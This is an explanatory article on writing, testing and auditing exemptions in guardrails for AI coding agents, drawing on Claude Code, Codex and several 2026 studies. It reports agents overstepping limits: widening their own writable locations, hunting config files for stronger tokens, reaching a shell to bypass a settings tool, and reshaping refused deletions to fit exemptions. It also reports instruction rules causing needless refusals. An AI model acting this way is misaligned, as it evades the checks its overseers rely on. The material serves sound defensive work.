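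The result depends on whether an action needs the approval of every decider or of just one. Suppose one decider wrongly accepts 20% of harmful actions and another 10%, and their mistakes are independent:

> Both must approve: 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of harmful actions get through
>
> Either may approve: 1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 28% get through

Requiring both deciders to approve also blocks more harmless work, since either can refuse it. Letting either decider approve enlarges the loophole, just as joining exemption conditions with "or" does. A fixed allowlist that takes effect before a classifier has this effect because the allowlist alone can approve an action. This is one reason auto mode suspends very broad allow rules.

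The 2% figure holds only if the deciders make different mistakes. Two models that read the same command will probably both miss a deletion hidden in a script. Of the 682 tasks that Wu and colleagues used, between 14.8% and 18.8% ended in harm under five approval systems that judge from text, only slightly less than the 19.7% with no approval. A company that already has one such system would probably gain more from adding a trial run or a check against trusted records than from adding a second model that reads the same text.

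## Writing an exemption that holds

A transaction, a classifier or a manager can apply an exemption reliably only if whoever wrote it has worked out what makes the exempt actions harmless. Two computer security principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 help with this.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse access unless a stated condition permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty rule for granting access usually refuses somebody who should have it, and that person complains, whereas a faulty rule for refusing access lets somebody in, and nobody may notice. Exemptions grant access, so their mistakes should also be easy to notice, but only if the condition is narrow. A condition like "contains `tmp/`" silently grants far more than its author meant.

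Complete mediation means checking every access against the current rules. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that save effort by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. A "don't ask again" rule reuses an earlier result in this way.

### Seven steps

The steps below start with the purpose of the exemption, because an author who starts with a pattern such as `tmp/` can easily find a purpose to suit it.

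1. State the harmless purpose. The author writes down the harm that the base rule prevents and why the exempt actions don't cause it. "Temporary files don't matter" is too vague to check. "Deleting a copy loses nothing while the original exists" is better, because somebody can test whether the original exists. If nobody can write such a sentence, the base rule should stand.

2. Find a fact that makes the harm impossible or unlikely. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has a useful pair of defaults. Anthropic lets the agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, but blocks it from clearing `/tmp` or another shared scratch folder by wildcard or by age. Who created something is better evidence that it's disposable than the name of the folder it sits in.

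3. Get that fact from a source the agent can't write to, such as the database server, the login service or the guardrail's own log. The text of the exemption needs the same protection as the facts it relies on.

4. Limit the action, the target, the quantity and the time. Anthropic applies most of these limits to approvals that users give in conversation. "You can force-push" clears nothing in auto mode, because the user has to name the branch as well. The approval then covers one action, unless the user grants it as a standing permission.

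5. Let hard prohibitions override the exemption. Claude Code's deny rules already do this, since no allow rule can override them. Codex has a similar rule for tools that describe themselves inconsistently. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a tool that advertises itself as destructive always needs approval, even if it also advertises itself as read-only. The author should also check what can override the prohibition. Inside Anthropic's classifier, a developer's own exception can cancel a soft block that the organisation added. And without centrally managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, an extension that the user installs can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

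6. Block or ask when the fact is missing. Claude Code denies an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict, and in Manual mode it asks about any command it can't fully parse. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes the same default for Codex's permission profiles, which are named sets of access rights. Once an administrator lists the profiles that users may choose, Codex denies all the others, including profiles that OpenAI adds in later versions.

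7. Record each use. OpenAI (2026) collects logs of prompts, approval decisions and tool results from its own staff's Codex sessions, which its security team uses to separate expected behaviour from mistakes. For an exemption, the record should also name the clause that applied, the fact behind it and the source of that fact.

### Removing the power to do harm

An exemption for dry runs normally relies on the program not to change any data. The company can avoid this by having the runtime start `custdb` with a read-only database account whenever the agent asks for a preview. If `custdb` ignores the `--dry-run` flag, or the agent writes `--dry-run=none`, the program sends its deletion but the database rejects it, so the guardrail doesn't have to interpret the flag.

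In the earlier notation, where *t* is the text of a command and *w* is the state of the system:

> If the account can't delete or change records, *P(t, w)* holds for every *t* and every *w*.

The loophole therefore can't lead to the loss of customer records. No text pattern can guarantee this, because a text pattern doesn't change what the program can do.

Terraform users can already work this way. HashiCorp lets them use separate AWS credentials for planning and applying. In an example from AWS, the planning role has read-only access to all AWS resources, and applying uses a separate role. HashiCorp also issues new temporary credentials for each run, and the cloud platform can limit their permissions based on the phase of the run. Restricting the planning role matters because planning can execute arbitrary code. That code can't use a read-only role to change the infrastructure, though it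 can still read whatever the role can read and perhaps send it elsewhere.

The drawback is that someone has to work out which permissions a preview needs. According to a reply in *Terraform plan permissions*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, planning generally needs only read permission, but the details depend on the providers (the extensions that connect Terraform to each service), the types of resource and where Terraform stores its state. If the role is too narrow, the preview fails, and an engineer in a hurry may then give the role more permissions than it needs.

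Some dry runs don't fit the scheme. Kubernetes sends dry-run requests to the same endpoints that make real changes, so that the preview resembles the real request as closely as possible. An account without access to those endpoints couldn't run the preview, so the server itself has to enforce the dry run.

Read-only credentials also fail if the program can find more powerful ones. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. If the company leaves the password for an account with write access in a settings file, the agent may find it without any plan to cheat. The preview should run in a sandbox that holds only the read-only account. That account also shouldn't be able to start jobs that another service runs with greater permissions, or the agent could cause a deletion indirectly.

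The agent also should not set up the account. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing, it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Anthropic says auto mode caught the mismatch, but a person could have avoided the risk by creating a read-only billing role once.

### When an agent can edit its own limits

Some agents can change the settings that hold their exemptions. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) describe a case from Dispach, a runtime they develop. A user asked an agent to create a file in the home directory, where the agent wasn't allowed to write. The agent added the home directory to its own list of writable locations, which the user hadn't asked for, and then created the file.

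In response, Hossain and Mahmud divided Dispach's settings into those that grant abilities, such as enabling a tool, and those that set limits, such as where the agent may write and who may message it. The agent may change the abilities. The tool for editing settings refuses any change to six protected limits, except that for one of them it refuses only the value that turns off a safety check. It blocks narrower limits too, because it can't always distinguish a narrower value from a wider one. It refuses even when the owner asks, because it can't distinguish the owner's messages from a stranger's. An owner who wants a wider limit has to edit the settings file by hand.

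#### The experiment

Hossain and Mahmud compared this refusal, which they call a containment floor, with written prohibitions in the agent's instructions. They wrote 18 requests:

- Six described a goal for which a protected setting was the shortest route. In one, the user wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network.
- Six named the change to make.
- Six were controls, which asked for legitimate changes that should succeed.

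Every request gave the agent permission to change its settings. One prohibition listed the protected settings by name, another described the forbidden effects without naming any setting, and a third did both. The researchers checked what each agent did by reading the calls it made and the saved file instead of trusting its reply.

The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna saved a protected change. In the last row, the tool descriptions also stated which settings were protected.

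| Protection | Requests that described a goal | Requests that named the change | Protected changes attempted, both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 25 of 72 |
| prohibition naming the settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 10 of 72 |
| prohibition describing the effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 | 19 of 72 |
| both prohibitions | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 4 of 36 |
| refusal by the tool | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 26 of 72 |
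| refusal, with protected settings named | 0 of 35 | 0 of 36 | 25 of 71 |

Each written prohibition worked on requests phrased in its own terms and had no measurable effect on the rest, so it behaved much like a text match even though a language model was reading it. With the two combined, changes were still saved in 4 of 36 cases, compared with 12 of 36 without protection in the same run.

With the tool's refusal in place, GPT-5.6 Luna and a small Llama model together attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. This was expected, because the code rejects those changes by design, but the result is worth reporting because the attempts show that the models did run into the refusal. In a pilot, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted a protected change in 15 of 24 cases and also saved none.

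The refusal didn't noticeably obstruct legitimate changes. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 22 of 35 controls with it and 21 of 36 without it. The completion rate was low in both groups partly because the model chose the wrong setting.

#### What the numbers mean

None of the 25 unprotected changes, about 35% of the requests, was an act of defiance. In the eight that followed a request for a goal, the model did what the user literally asked. In preliminary runs without permission to change settings, it left them alone. The file request led to no saved change in 24 passes, so the experiment never reproduced the incident that prompted the work. The 35% rate applies to these particular requests and doesn't measure how often agents widen their limits in general.

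The evidence about wording is also weaker than the counts suggest, because there were only six requests of each type, each repeated several times, and repeats of the same request tend to give the same result. Hossain and Mahmud were also testing their own runtime. They later found that it had placed the user's message after the agent's actions from the second model call of a turn onward, which may have affected some counts.

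The refusal covers only changes made through the tool. An agent with a shell can rewrite the settings file directly, and the agent is allowed to turn on the shell because doing so counts as enabling an ability. In another test, with requests written to find gaps, the model attempted a protected change in 33 of 98 cases and saved none through the tool. But when one request asked the agent to stop being denied, the model opened the route to a shell in all five valid passes. This is a failure of complete mediation, because the guardrail checks every change made through the tool but the agent can bypass the tool.

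Claude Code guards against more ways of adding an unauthorised exemption. An allow rule in a settings file can't pre-approve changes to Claude Code's own configuration, whether the agent uses the editing tool or a shell command. The classifier also ignores auto mode rules in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project or a build step could otherwise add exemptions for itself. Ordinary allow rules in a shared project file take effect only after the user trusts the folder, but prohibitions in the same file apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

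### Suspending and saving broad rules

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, including those for every shell command, for interpreters such as Python, and for package managers' run commands, which start scripts that a project defines. Anthropic explains that if these rules stayed active, the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the classifier. Claude Code doesn't change the settings files, and it restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode.

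To do this, Claude Code needs a list of rules that are too broad. This is a kind of denylist, and Anthropic says that any such list "will inevitably be incomplete". Before version 2.1.236, for example, Claude Code left rules for its Monitor tool in force, although Monitor runs shell commands. A rule allowing the whole tool therefore let those commands skip the classifier.

A stricter setting, `classifyAllShell`, suspends every allow rule for shell commands in auto mode, so that a narrow rule such as `npm test` can't let a destructive argument bypass the classifier. Commands that an allow rule would have approved immediately now each wait for a classifier call. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, and a company whose agents work near customer records can probably accept the delay. Neither setting deletes the allow rules, so a user who returns to Manual mode gets the broad `python`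 rule back, with no classifier to check the commands it allows.

Claude Code also limits the exemptions it offers to save. If the prompt can't show everything a "don't ask again" rule would allow, the user can only approve the action once or write a rule by hand. If someone approves a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, so approving `git status && npm test` saves a rule only for `npm test`. If someone approves a file whose name contains an asterisk, Claude Code stores the asterisk as an ordinary character, so the rule covers only that file.

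These limits stop a saved rule from being broader than the text the user saw, although `npm test *` still allows arguments the user hasn't seen.

Anthropic also interprets the same text differently depending on whether a rule allows or denies. An allow rule applies to a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, only if both the link and the file it leads to match the rule. A deny rule applies if either matches. If a command begins by setting an unfamiliar variable, an allow rule no longer matches it but a deny rule still does. Any guardrail author can copy this approach, so that when the software cannot determine what a command means, only the prohibition still applies and the likely result is an unnecessary prompt.

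In OpenAI's Codex, a rule can list examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these examples whenever it loads the rules. The sample rule for viewing a pull request with `gh pr view` lists three commands that should match and one that shouldn't because an option comes before the word "view". An author who carelessly widens the pattern will find out before the rule takes effect, provided that one of the examples covers the mistake.

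Codex also splits a simple chain of commands into its parts and applies the strictest result, so permission for `git add` doesn't cover a deletion chained to it. If the script contains variables, wildcards or redirection, Codex doesn't split it but treats it as a single shell command, and a rule for `git add` no longer matches.

Each Codex rule can include a written justification. OpenAI's rule for Kubernetes lets its staff's agents run `get`, `describe` and `logs`, and its justification is "Allows Kubernetes resource inspection for debugging." This helps reviewers by recording what the exemption is for, but it doesn't complete the first of the seven steps because it doesn't explain why the inspection is harmless. Logs, for example, can contain customer data.

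### The invented guardrail, rewritten

With the seven steps applied, the invented guardrail looks like this:

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| base rule | block deletion commands | one tool can delete customer records, and it accepts only a list of record numbers; no other account the agent can reach is able to delete them |
| dry run | the command has `--dry-run` | previews run under an account that can read record numbers and status, and can't write |
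| temporary copies | the command contains `tmp/` | the guardrail's log shows that the agent made these copies in this session, and the database confirms that identical originals still exist |
| approval | the change was approved | every record is on a list of at most 100 that a manager approved in the past 24 hours; no record has changed since, and the list is unused |
| hard prohibition | none | never delete a record under legal hold |
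| missing fact | not stated | block, and tell the agent which fact is missing |
| record | none | log the clause, the records, the facts and their sources |

The preview no longer needs an exemption, because its account can't delete. For real deletions, let *D* be the records the agent wants to delete, *H* the records under legal hold, *C* the copies that meet the conditions above, and *A* the records on a valid approved list. The tool deletes only if:

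> *D* ∩ *H* is empty, and either *D* ⊆ *C* or *D* ⊆ *A*

The new base rule puts complete mediation into practice. The tool receives record numbers instead of a shell command, so comments, wildcards and semicolons have no effect, and a script can't bypass the guardrail to delete records. But someone has to build the tool and convert every existing script that deletes customer records. The tool also becomes a single point of failure, because a fault in it or a leak of its credentials would expose every record.

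For previews, the restricted account makes a false or ignored flag harmless. The account can read only record numbers and status, so a preview of `custdb delete --all` no longer gives the agent a copy of the customer list. However, there is a second account to maintain, a manager who wants names has to look them up elsewhere, and a preview can still go out of date.

The clause on temporary copies changes the most. Deleting a copy loses nothing while the original exists, so the clause now requires a check that it does. The database locks the originals, compares them with the copies and deletes the copies in one transaction, so nobody can remove an original partway through. If a migration has left the only copy of a record in `tmp/`, the check finds no original and the tool refuses to delete the copy. The same check stops an agent that has moved live records into the folder from deleting them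 there.

This is less convenient than matching `tmp/`, because the agent needs approval to delete copies from last week's session or a colleague's, as well as any copy it has edited, which no longer counts as identical. Even when every check passes, a colleague may have started using a copy that the agent made, as in the Gray Swan scenario where an agent deleted a file another team still needed. The company could restore the copy from the original, but the colleague's work would stop in the meantime.

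The approval clause ties consent to particular records, so an approval for 12 duplicates can't cover 4,000 customers, and the agent can't create an approval by filling in a field. The limit of 100 keeps the list short enough to read, but it also turns a cleanup of 4,000 records into 40 approvals, which brings back the risk of approval fatigue. A higher limit would mean fewer prompts but longer lists. To choose a limit, the company has to find out how well its managers catch a wrong record on lists of different lengths, because no wording of the clause helps if the manager approves the wrong list.

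Legal holds override every other clause, and the tool treats a record as held if the legal department's system doesn't respond. An outage of that system stops all deletions, even of spare copies. For evidence in a lawsuit, waiting is better than working from a saved list of holds, which might be missing one that a lawyer placed that morning. Such a list is the kind of remembered result Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

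One gap remains that no exemption can close, because the base rule covers only deletion. The agent's everyday account may need permission to update customer records, and an agent with that permission can destroy a record by overwriting every field with blanks. The rewritten guardrail doesn't prevent this. To close the gap, the company has to widen the base rule to cover overwriting, then repeat the seven steps for the harmless updates that the wider rule blocks.

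## Testing, auditing and retiring exemptions

The rewritten guardrail may still contain mistakes that no enforcement software would catch. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* argues that mistakes in writing a policy are plausibly at least as big a risk as failures to enforce it, yet the enforcement research it surveys assumes the policy is correct. The company therefore has to look for these mistakes itself, before it releases an exemption and while the exemption is in force.

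### Paired cases

A good way to test an exemption is to run the same request twice, once where it is harmless and once where it isn't. In each row below, the agent asks the company's tool to delete records 101 to 112.

| Clause | Harmless version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| temporary copies | all 12 are copies with identical originals | a migration has removed one original |
| approval: scope | a manager approved all 12 records | the approved list leaves out record 107 |
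| approval: changes | no record has changed since the approval | customer 104 has placed an order since |
| legal hold | all 12 are on an approved list and none is under hold | a lawyer put record 110 under hold this morning |

The tool should delete all 12 records in the harmless version and none in the harmful one. An exemption based only on the text of the request fails one case in every pair.

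*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses a similar method. It keeps the original task instruction and changes the environment so that a plausible action becomes unsafe, but always leaves a safe way to finish the task. The company's tests should also leave a safe way to finish, because otherwise a guardrail that blocks everything would look perfect on the harmful cases.

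*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tested four guardrails on 24 scenarios in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful. In one, a background process is writing heavily to a file server. Logging the activity and waiting is reasonable if the writes coincide with the nightly archiving job, but harmful if a monitor shows the process encrypting thousands of files, because waiting lets it finish. Three guardrails that saw only the action caught none of the 24 harmful cases. The fourth, a model that also saw the system's state, caught all 24 and blocked none of the correct responses.

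That perfect score is an upper limit, since Choi and Kwon gave the model the facts that decided each case. In real use, somebody has to get those facts to the guardrail. But the result shows that a smarter judge can't make up for missing evidence. The same model caught nothing and blocked 6 of the 24 correct responses when it was given a fixed policy and no system state.

### Judging a test by its result

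To decide whether a guardrail passed a test, testers need to check the outcome of the run as well as the guardrail's log. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests agents that act through a physical or simulated body, reports two separate rates: how often the guardrail never intervenes in an unsafe run, and how often the harm is present at the end. For example, a guardrail might block an agent from deleting customer records and log the block, but the agent could then destroy the same records by overwriting them. A guardrail can also miss a harmful request that the agent then fails to carry out for an unrelated reason.

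The company should therefore run each case in a disposable copy of its system that contains invented customer data, and compare the records before and after. The comparison should include outgoing messages and newly created files, to catch leaks as well as deletions.

### Checking every route to the same effect

An exemption's conditions don't help if the agent can produce the same effect through a tool the guardrail doesn't check. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a system that locks certain files while an agent rebuilds an application. In four trials, Fawcett told agents to try to change a locked file. The lock stopped both attempts made with the editing and writing tools it covered, but missed both attempts made through another tool. Four trials are too few to estimate how often the lock fails, but they show that agents can bypass it.

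Fawcett later found that the check shipped to users for one of the rules had crashed on every call, while the surrounding software kept running. Nothing enforced that rule until a fix on 22 September 2026. The blocks that Fawcett had reported came from a separate check in the test setup. So a company has to test the version it will run, and it can't assume that agents are behaving well because nothing is being blocked.

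*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) guards against this by starting each test only after the control has refused an action that its policy must deny. The software then runs 15 fixed actions and compares the control's records with those of a sensor in the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs reach files and the network.

They also list 15 paths by which an agent can act. By their analysis, a gateway in front of remote tool servers checks one of these paths, and permission checks inside the harness cover five. Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel, including jobs the agent hands to a scheduler and processes that keep running after the original command returns. The test runs covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of this rests on analysis rather than measurement.

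Moving the control into the kernel helps less than the analysis suggests. A kernel control can in principle check 13 of the 15 paths, but ActPlane, the one that Toyoda and colleagues ran, checked only 7 of the 15 test actions and missed all seven tool calls. *ActPlane* (2026) reports much better results on its own set of 190 traces, where the tool still detected violations hidden behind a harmless-looking command, while filters on prompts or tool calls caught almost none. These results are compatible because a kernel control checks only the kinds of event its developers have connected it to.

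*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that the monitor must cover every channel through which a relevant action can reach the outside world. At the invented company, these might include the deletion tool, direct database connections, scheduled jobs, the import command and any other service that acts on the agent's behalf. A tester should try to destroy an invented record through each one.

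The company can also look for routes that nobody thought to list by comparing the database's own record of deletions with the guardrail's log each night. If a deletion by the agent appears only in the database's record, the agent used a route that the guardrail doesn't check.

### Why some cases must stay hidden from the author

If an author keeps adjusting an exemption until every test passes, the tests show only that it fits those cases. To find out how it handles others, the company has to hold some cases back from the author and test the exemption on them.

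Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, used 642 documented failures of coding agents on 382 tasks. They set aside 100 tasks for testing and derived 15 rules from 461 failures on the other 282. They split the failures by task because one task can produce several similar failures, and a rule derived from one of them would face an easy test on the others. Each rule has an "Unless" field for cases in which the task authorises the action. For example, an agent must not weaken a failing test unless its task is to correct that test.

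The rules are instructions that the agent reads, so no software enforces them. Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on each held-out task three times with the rules and three times without:

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| abnormal behaviour, such as changes outside the task | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| all legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
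| full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules clearly helped on tasks that had played no part in writing them. They also made the agent refuse or abandon legitimate work in nearly a fifth of runs, which a test with only harmful cases would have missed. (The fall in completed work, from 49% to 42%, could be due to chance.)

But the held-out tasks were not very different from the others. Each contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, and all the runs used the same software project. The study tests whether the rules work on new tasks, but provides little evidence about new kinds of failure or other models. The reviewers could also tell which runs had the rules.

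The invented company can divide its past deletions by job between writing the exemption and held-out testing, so that 40 commands from one cleanup stay together. Once the author changes the exemption to fix a failure on a held-out case, that case is no longer held out, and the company needs a new one. If an agent helps write the exemption, it shouldn't be able to see or run the held-out tests. Fawcett found that agents could learn the expected answer to a withheld test from its failure message.

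### Which exemptions to review first

A company with dozens of exemptions can't review them all at once, but it can rank them by exposure. Lyu and colleagues calculated exposure as the number of harmful attempts multiplied by the share wrongly accepted.

Suppose the company has widened its base rule to cover overwriting, and now has an exemption for routine updates to contact details. These figures are invented:

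| Exemption | Harmful attempts per 10,000 actions | Share wrongly accepted | Misuses per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| approved lists | 8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| temporary copies | 30 | 4% | 1.2 |
| contact updates | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

The approval exemption comes first, even though agents misuse it less often than they try to misuse the copies exemption and its check is much stricter than the one for updates. Logs and test runs can provide the number of attempts, and the harmful case in each pair can be used to measure the acceptance rate.

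Exposure measures the number of misuses but not their severity. If a typical misuse of the update exemption destroys 400 records and a typical misuse of either of the others destroys 10, the expected losses per 10,000 actions are 360 records for updates, 20 for approvals and 12 for copies. In that case, the company should start with the update exemption.

These estimates can go out of date when the company changes models. A new model may attempt the same misuse much more or less often. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. The acceptance rate can also change, even if the check stays the same, because a new model may word its requests differently. Lyu and colleagues found that a grader's acceptance rate for one worthless answer could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average rate for answers of the same type.

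A new model may also find a pattern that the old model never produced, so an attempt rate of zero for the old model may not hold for the new one. The company should repeat the measurements with the new model before giving it the old exemptions.

### Auditing a random sample

After release, an auditor should regularly check a random sample of the actions that an exemption let through. The company should draw the sample from the guardrail's log after the actions have run, so that neither the agent nor its user can predict which ones the auditor will check.

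If the auditor checks a share *q* of exempted actions and *n* of them are misuses, then:

> Chance of noticing at least one misuse = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a company audits a random 5% of an exemption's uses, the chance of catching at least one of 50 misuses is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. For a single misuse the chance is 0.05, and it takes 14 misuses for it to exceed one half. Random audits are therefore likely to find frequent misuse but can easily miss a rare disaster. If a single misuse would be unacceptable, the company needs to check every use, preferably before the action runs.

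The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every misuse in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half, the effective value of *q* is 2.5%, and the chance of noticing any of the 50 falls to 0.72. If the auditor recognises only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, the chance falls to 0.29.

An auditor should do better than those testers, having more time and being able to see what the action did. Dai and Wang's three reviewers, who had the full history and the changed files, agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but that doesn't prove they were right. The company can test its auditors by adding a few known misuses to the queue and counting how many they find.

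#### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no misuse. If the true misuse rate is *u*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *u*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

> (1 − *u*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *u* ≈ 1%

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen uses of an exemption and finds no misuse, the company can say with 95% confidence that the misuse rate is below about 1%. If agents use the exemption 10,000 times a month, there could still be nearly 100 misuses a month. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 uses and find no misuse. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every misuse. If the auditor recognises only half of them, 300 clean checks show only that the rate is below about 2%.

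The calculation also treats the 300 actions as independent. If they came from three long sessions, they may be closer to three observations than to 300, so the sample should cover many sessions and users.

More importantly, the bound describes the period of the audit and applies later only if behaviour stays the same. *What Can Be Enforced?* makes a related point about guardrails in general. Once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, results from unguarded runs may not predict what happens with the guardrail in place. Suppose the 300 clean actions date from January, and in February the company tightens a neighbouring rule. Agents that relied on the old rule may start using this exemption, and the misuse rate could rise to 5% without contradicting the January audit. A new model, new instructions or an attacker who has learned the exemption's wording could also raise the rate. After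 any such change, the count of clean audits should restart from zero.

### Warning signs in the log

A random sample may take weeks to reveal a new kind of misuse. Three patterns in the log can show it sooner.

One possible sign that an exemption has become a loophole is that agents use it more after refusals. Sessions with refusals may involve more deletions anyway, so it is better to compare use before and after a refusal in the same session than across different sessions.

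Stronger evidence is a refused action that is tried again in a form that qualifies for an exemption. Auditors should search for these by the records affected rather than the wording, because an agent would change the wording. Some matches will be innocent, such as when an agent that lacked approval obtained it and tried again, which is how the exemption should work. There should be few enough matches for an auditor to read them all.

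The company can also use these matches to make its first direct estimate of *s*, the share of harmful actions reshaped to fit an exemption. Suppose an auditor finds 200 refused deletions that would have been harmful, and in 30 of those cases the agent later destroyed the same records through an exemption. Then *s* is about 15%. In the earlier example, where reviewers caught 17% of harmful actions, the exemption stopped being worthwhile once *s* reached 11%. The true value of *s* may be above 15%, because an agent that expects a refusal can use the exempt form from the start, which leaves no refusal to match.

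The last sign is that nobody uses the exemption. An unused exemption saves no one any time but can still be exploited. Before removing it, the company should find out whether a yearly job needs it and whether the log is working. If the log suddenly shows no use of a frequently used exemption, the cause could be a broken check like Fawcett's.

### Expiry, ownership and renewal

Organisations have long managed exceptions to their security policies, and several publish rules for doing so. None of the rules below is about agent guardrails, but most apply to them too.

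Microsoft's *exemption structure* describes exemptions in Azure Policy, a service that checks cloud resources against an organisation's rules. An exemption can have an expiry date, after which Azure keeps the record but stops applying the exemption. Microsoft's example also records who requested the exemption, who approved it and when, and the related ticket, although these fields are optional. Someone who controls a resource still needs an extra permission over the rule to exempt that resource from it.

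Azure also classes exemptions as "mitigated", when the organisation meets the policy's purpose in another way, or "waiver", when it temporarily accepts not complying. The invented company's clause on temporary copies is mitigated, because a check for the originals protects the records. Letting an agent skip that check during an outage would be a waiver, and it should expire much sooner.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017), a regularly updated set of baseline security measures, tells organisations to keep exceptions few and narrow, document and approve them, and regularly review whether they are still needed. Under the directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide*, a measure counts as not implemented if the system's owner merely accepts the risk of leaving it out, without adequate compensating controls. WA SOC's *Essential Eight Assessment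 Process Guide 2022* (2022) gives the example of an organisation that couldn't patch a server. It planned to retire the server within two months but still had to reduce the risk in the meantime.

The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025) sets stricter rules for US federal agencies that want to waive a minimum safeguard for high-impact AI. The agency's chief AI officer must determine in writing that applying the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this responsibility and may revoke a waiver at any time. The officer must also recertify each waiver every year, reassess it after significant changes in how the agency uses the AI, and report within 30 days of granting or revoking it.

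A yearly review is probably too slow for an exemption that software uses thousands of times a day. At 10,000 uses a month, a 1% misuse rate would produce 1,200 misuses before the review. The company could set these terms for its temporary-copies exemption:

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| owner | a named manager responsible for customer data |
| reason | deleting a copy loses nothing while an identical original exists |
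| category | mitigated |
| expiry | after 90 days, or earlier if the model, deletion tool or database changes |
| evidence for renewal | number of uses, audit results, refused actions repeated in exempt form, and paired tests on the current model |

When an exemption expires, the base rule should apply again automatically. A forgotten exemption is then safe, though its expiry may be inconvenient. If expiry blocks a hundred agents, users may respond by writing broader rules, so the owner needs a warning a couple of weeks ahead. Renewal should also require more than a click. A manager renewing 60 exemptions in an afternoon can develop approval fatigue as easily as a programmer answering 60 prompts, which is another reason to require evidence and let unused exemptions lapse.

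Before retiring an exemption that people still use, the company can test last month's logged actions against the rules without that exemption to see which ones the rules would block. This gives only a first estimate, because agents will change what they propose once the exemption is gone. The company should also remove any accounts and credentials that existed only for the exemption, and then check whether the refused actions start to appear under another exemption. If they do, it should review that exemption next.
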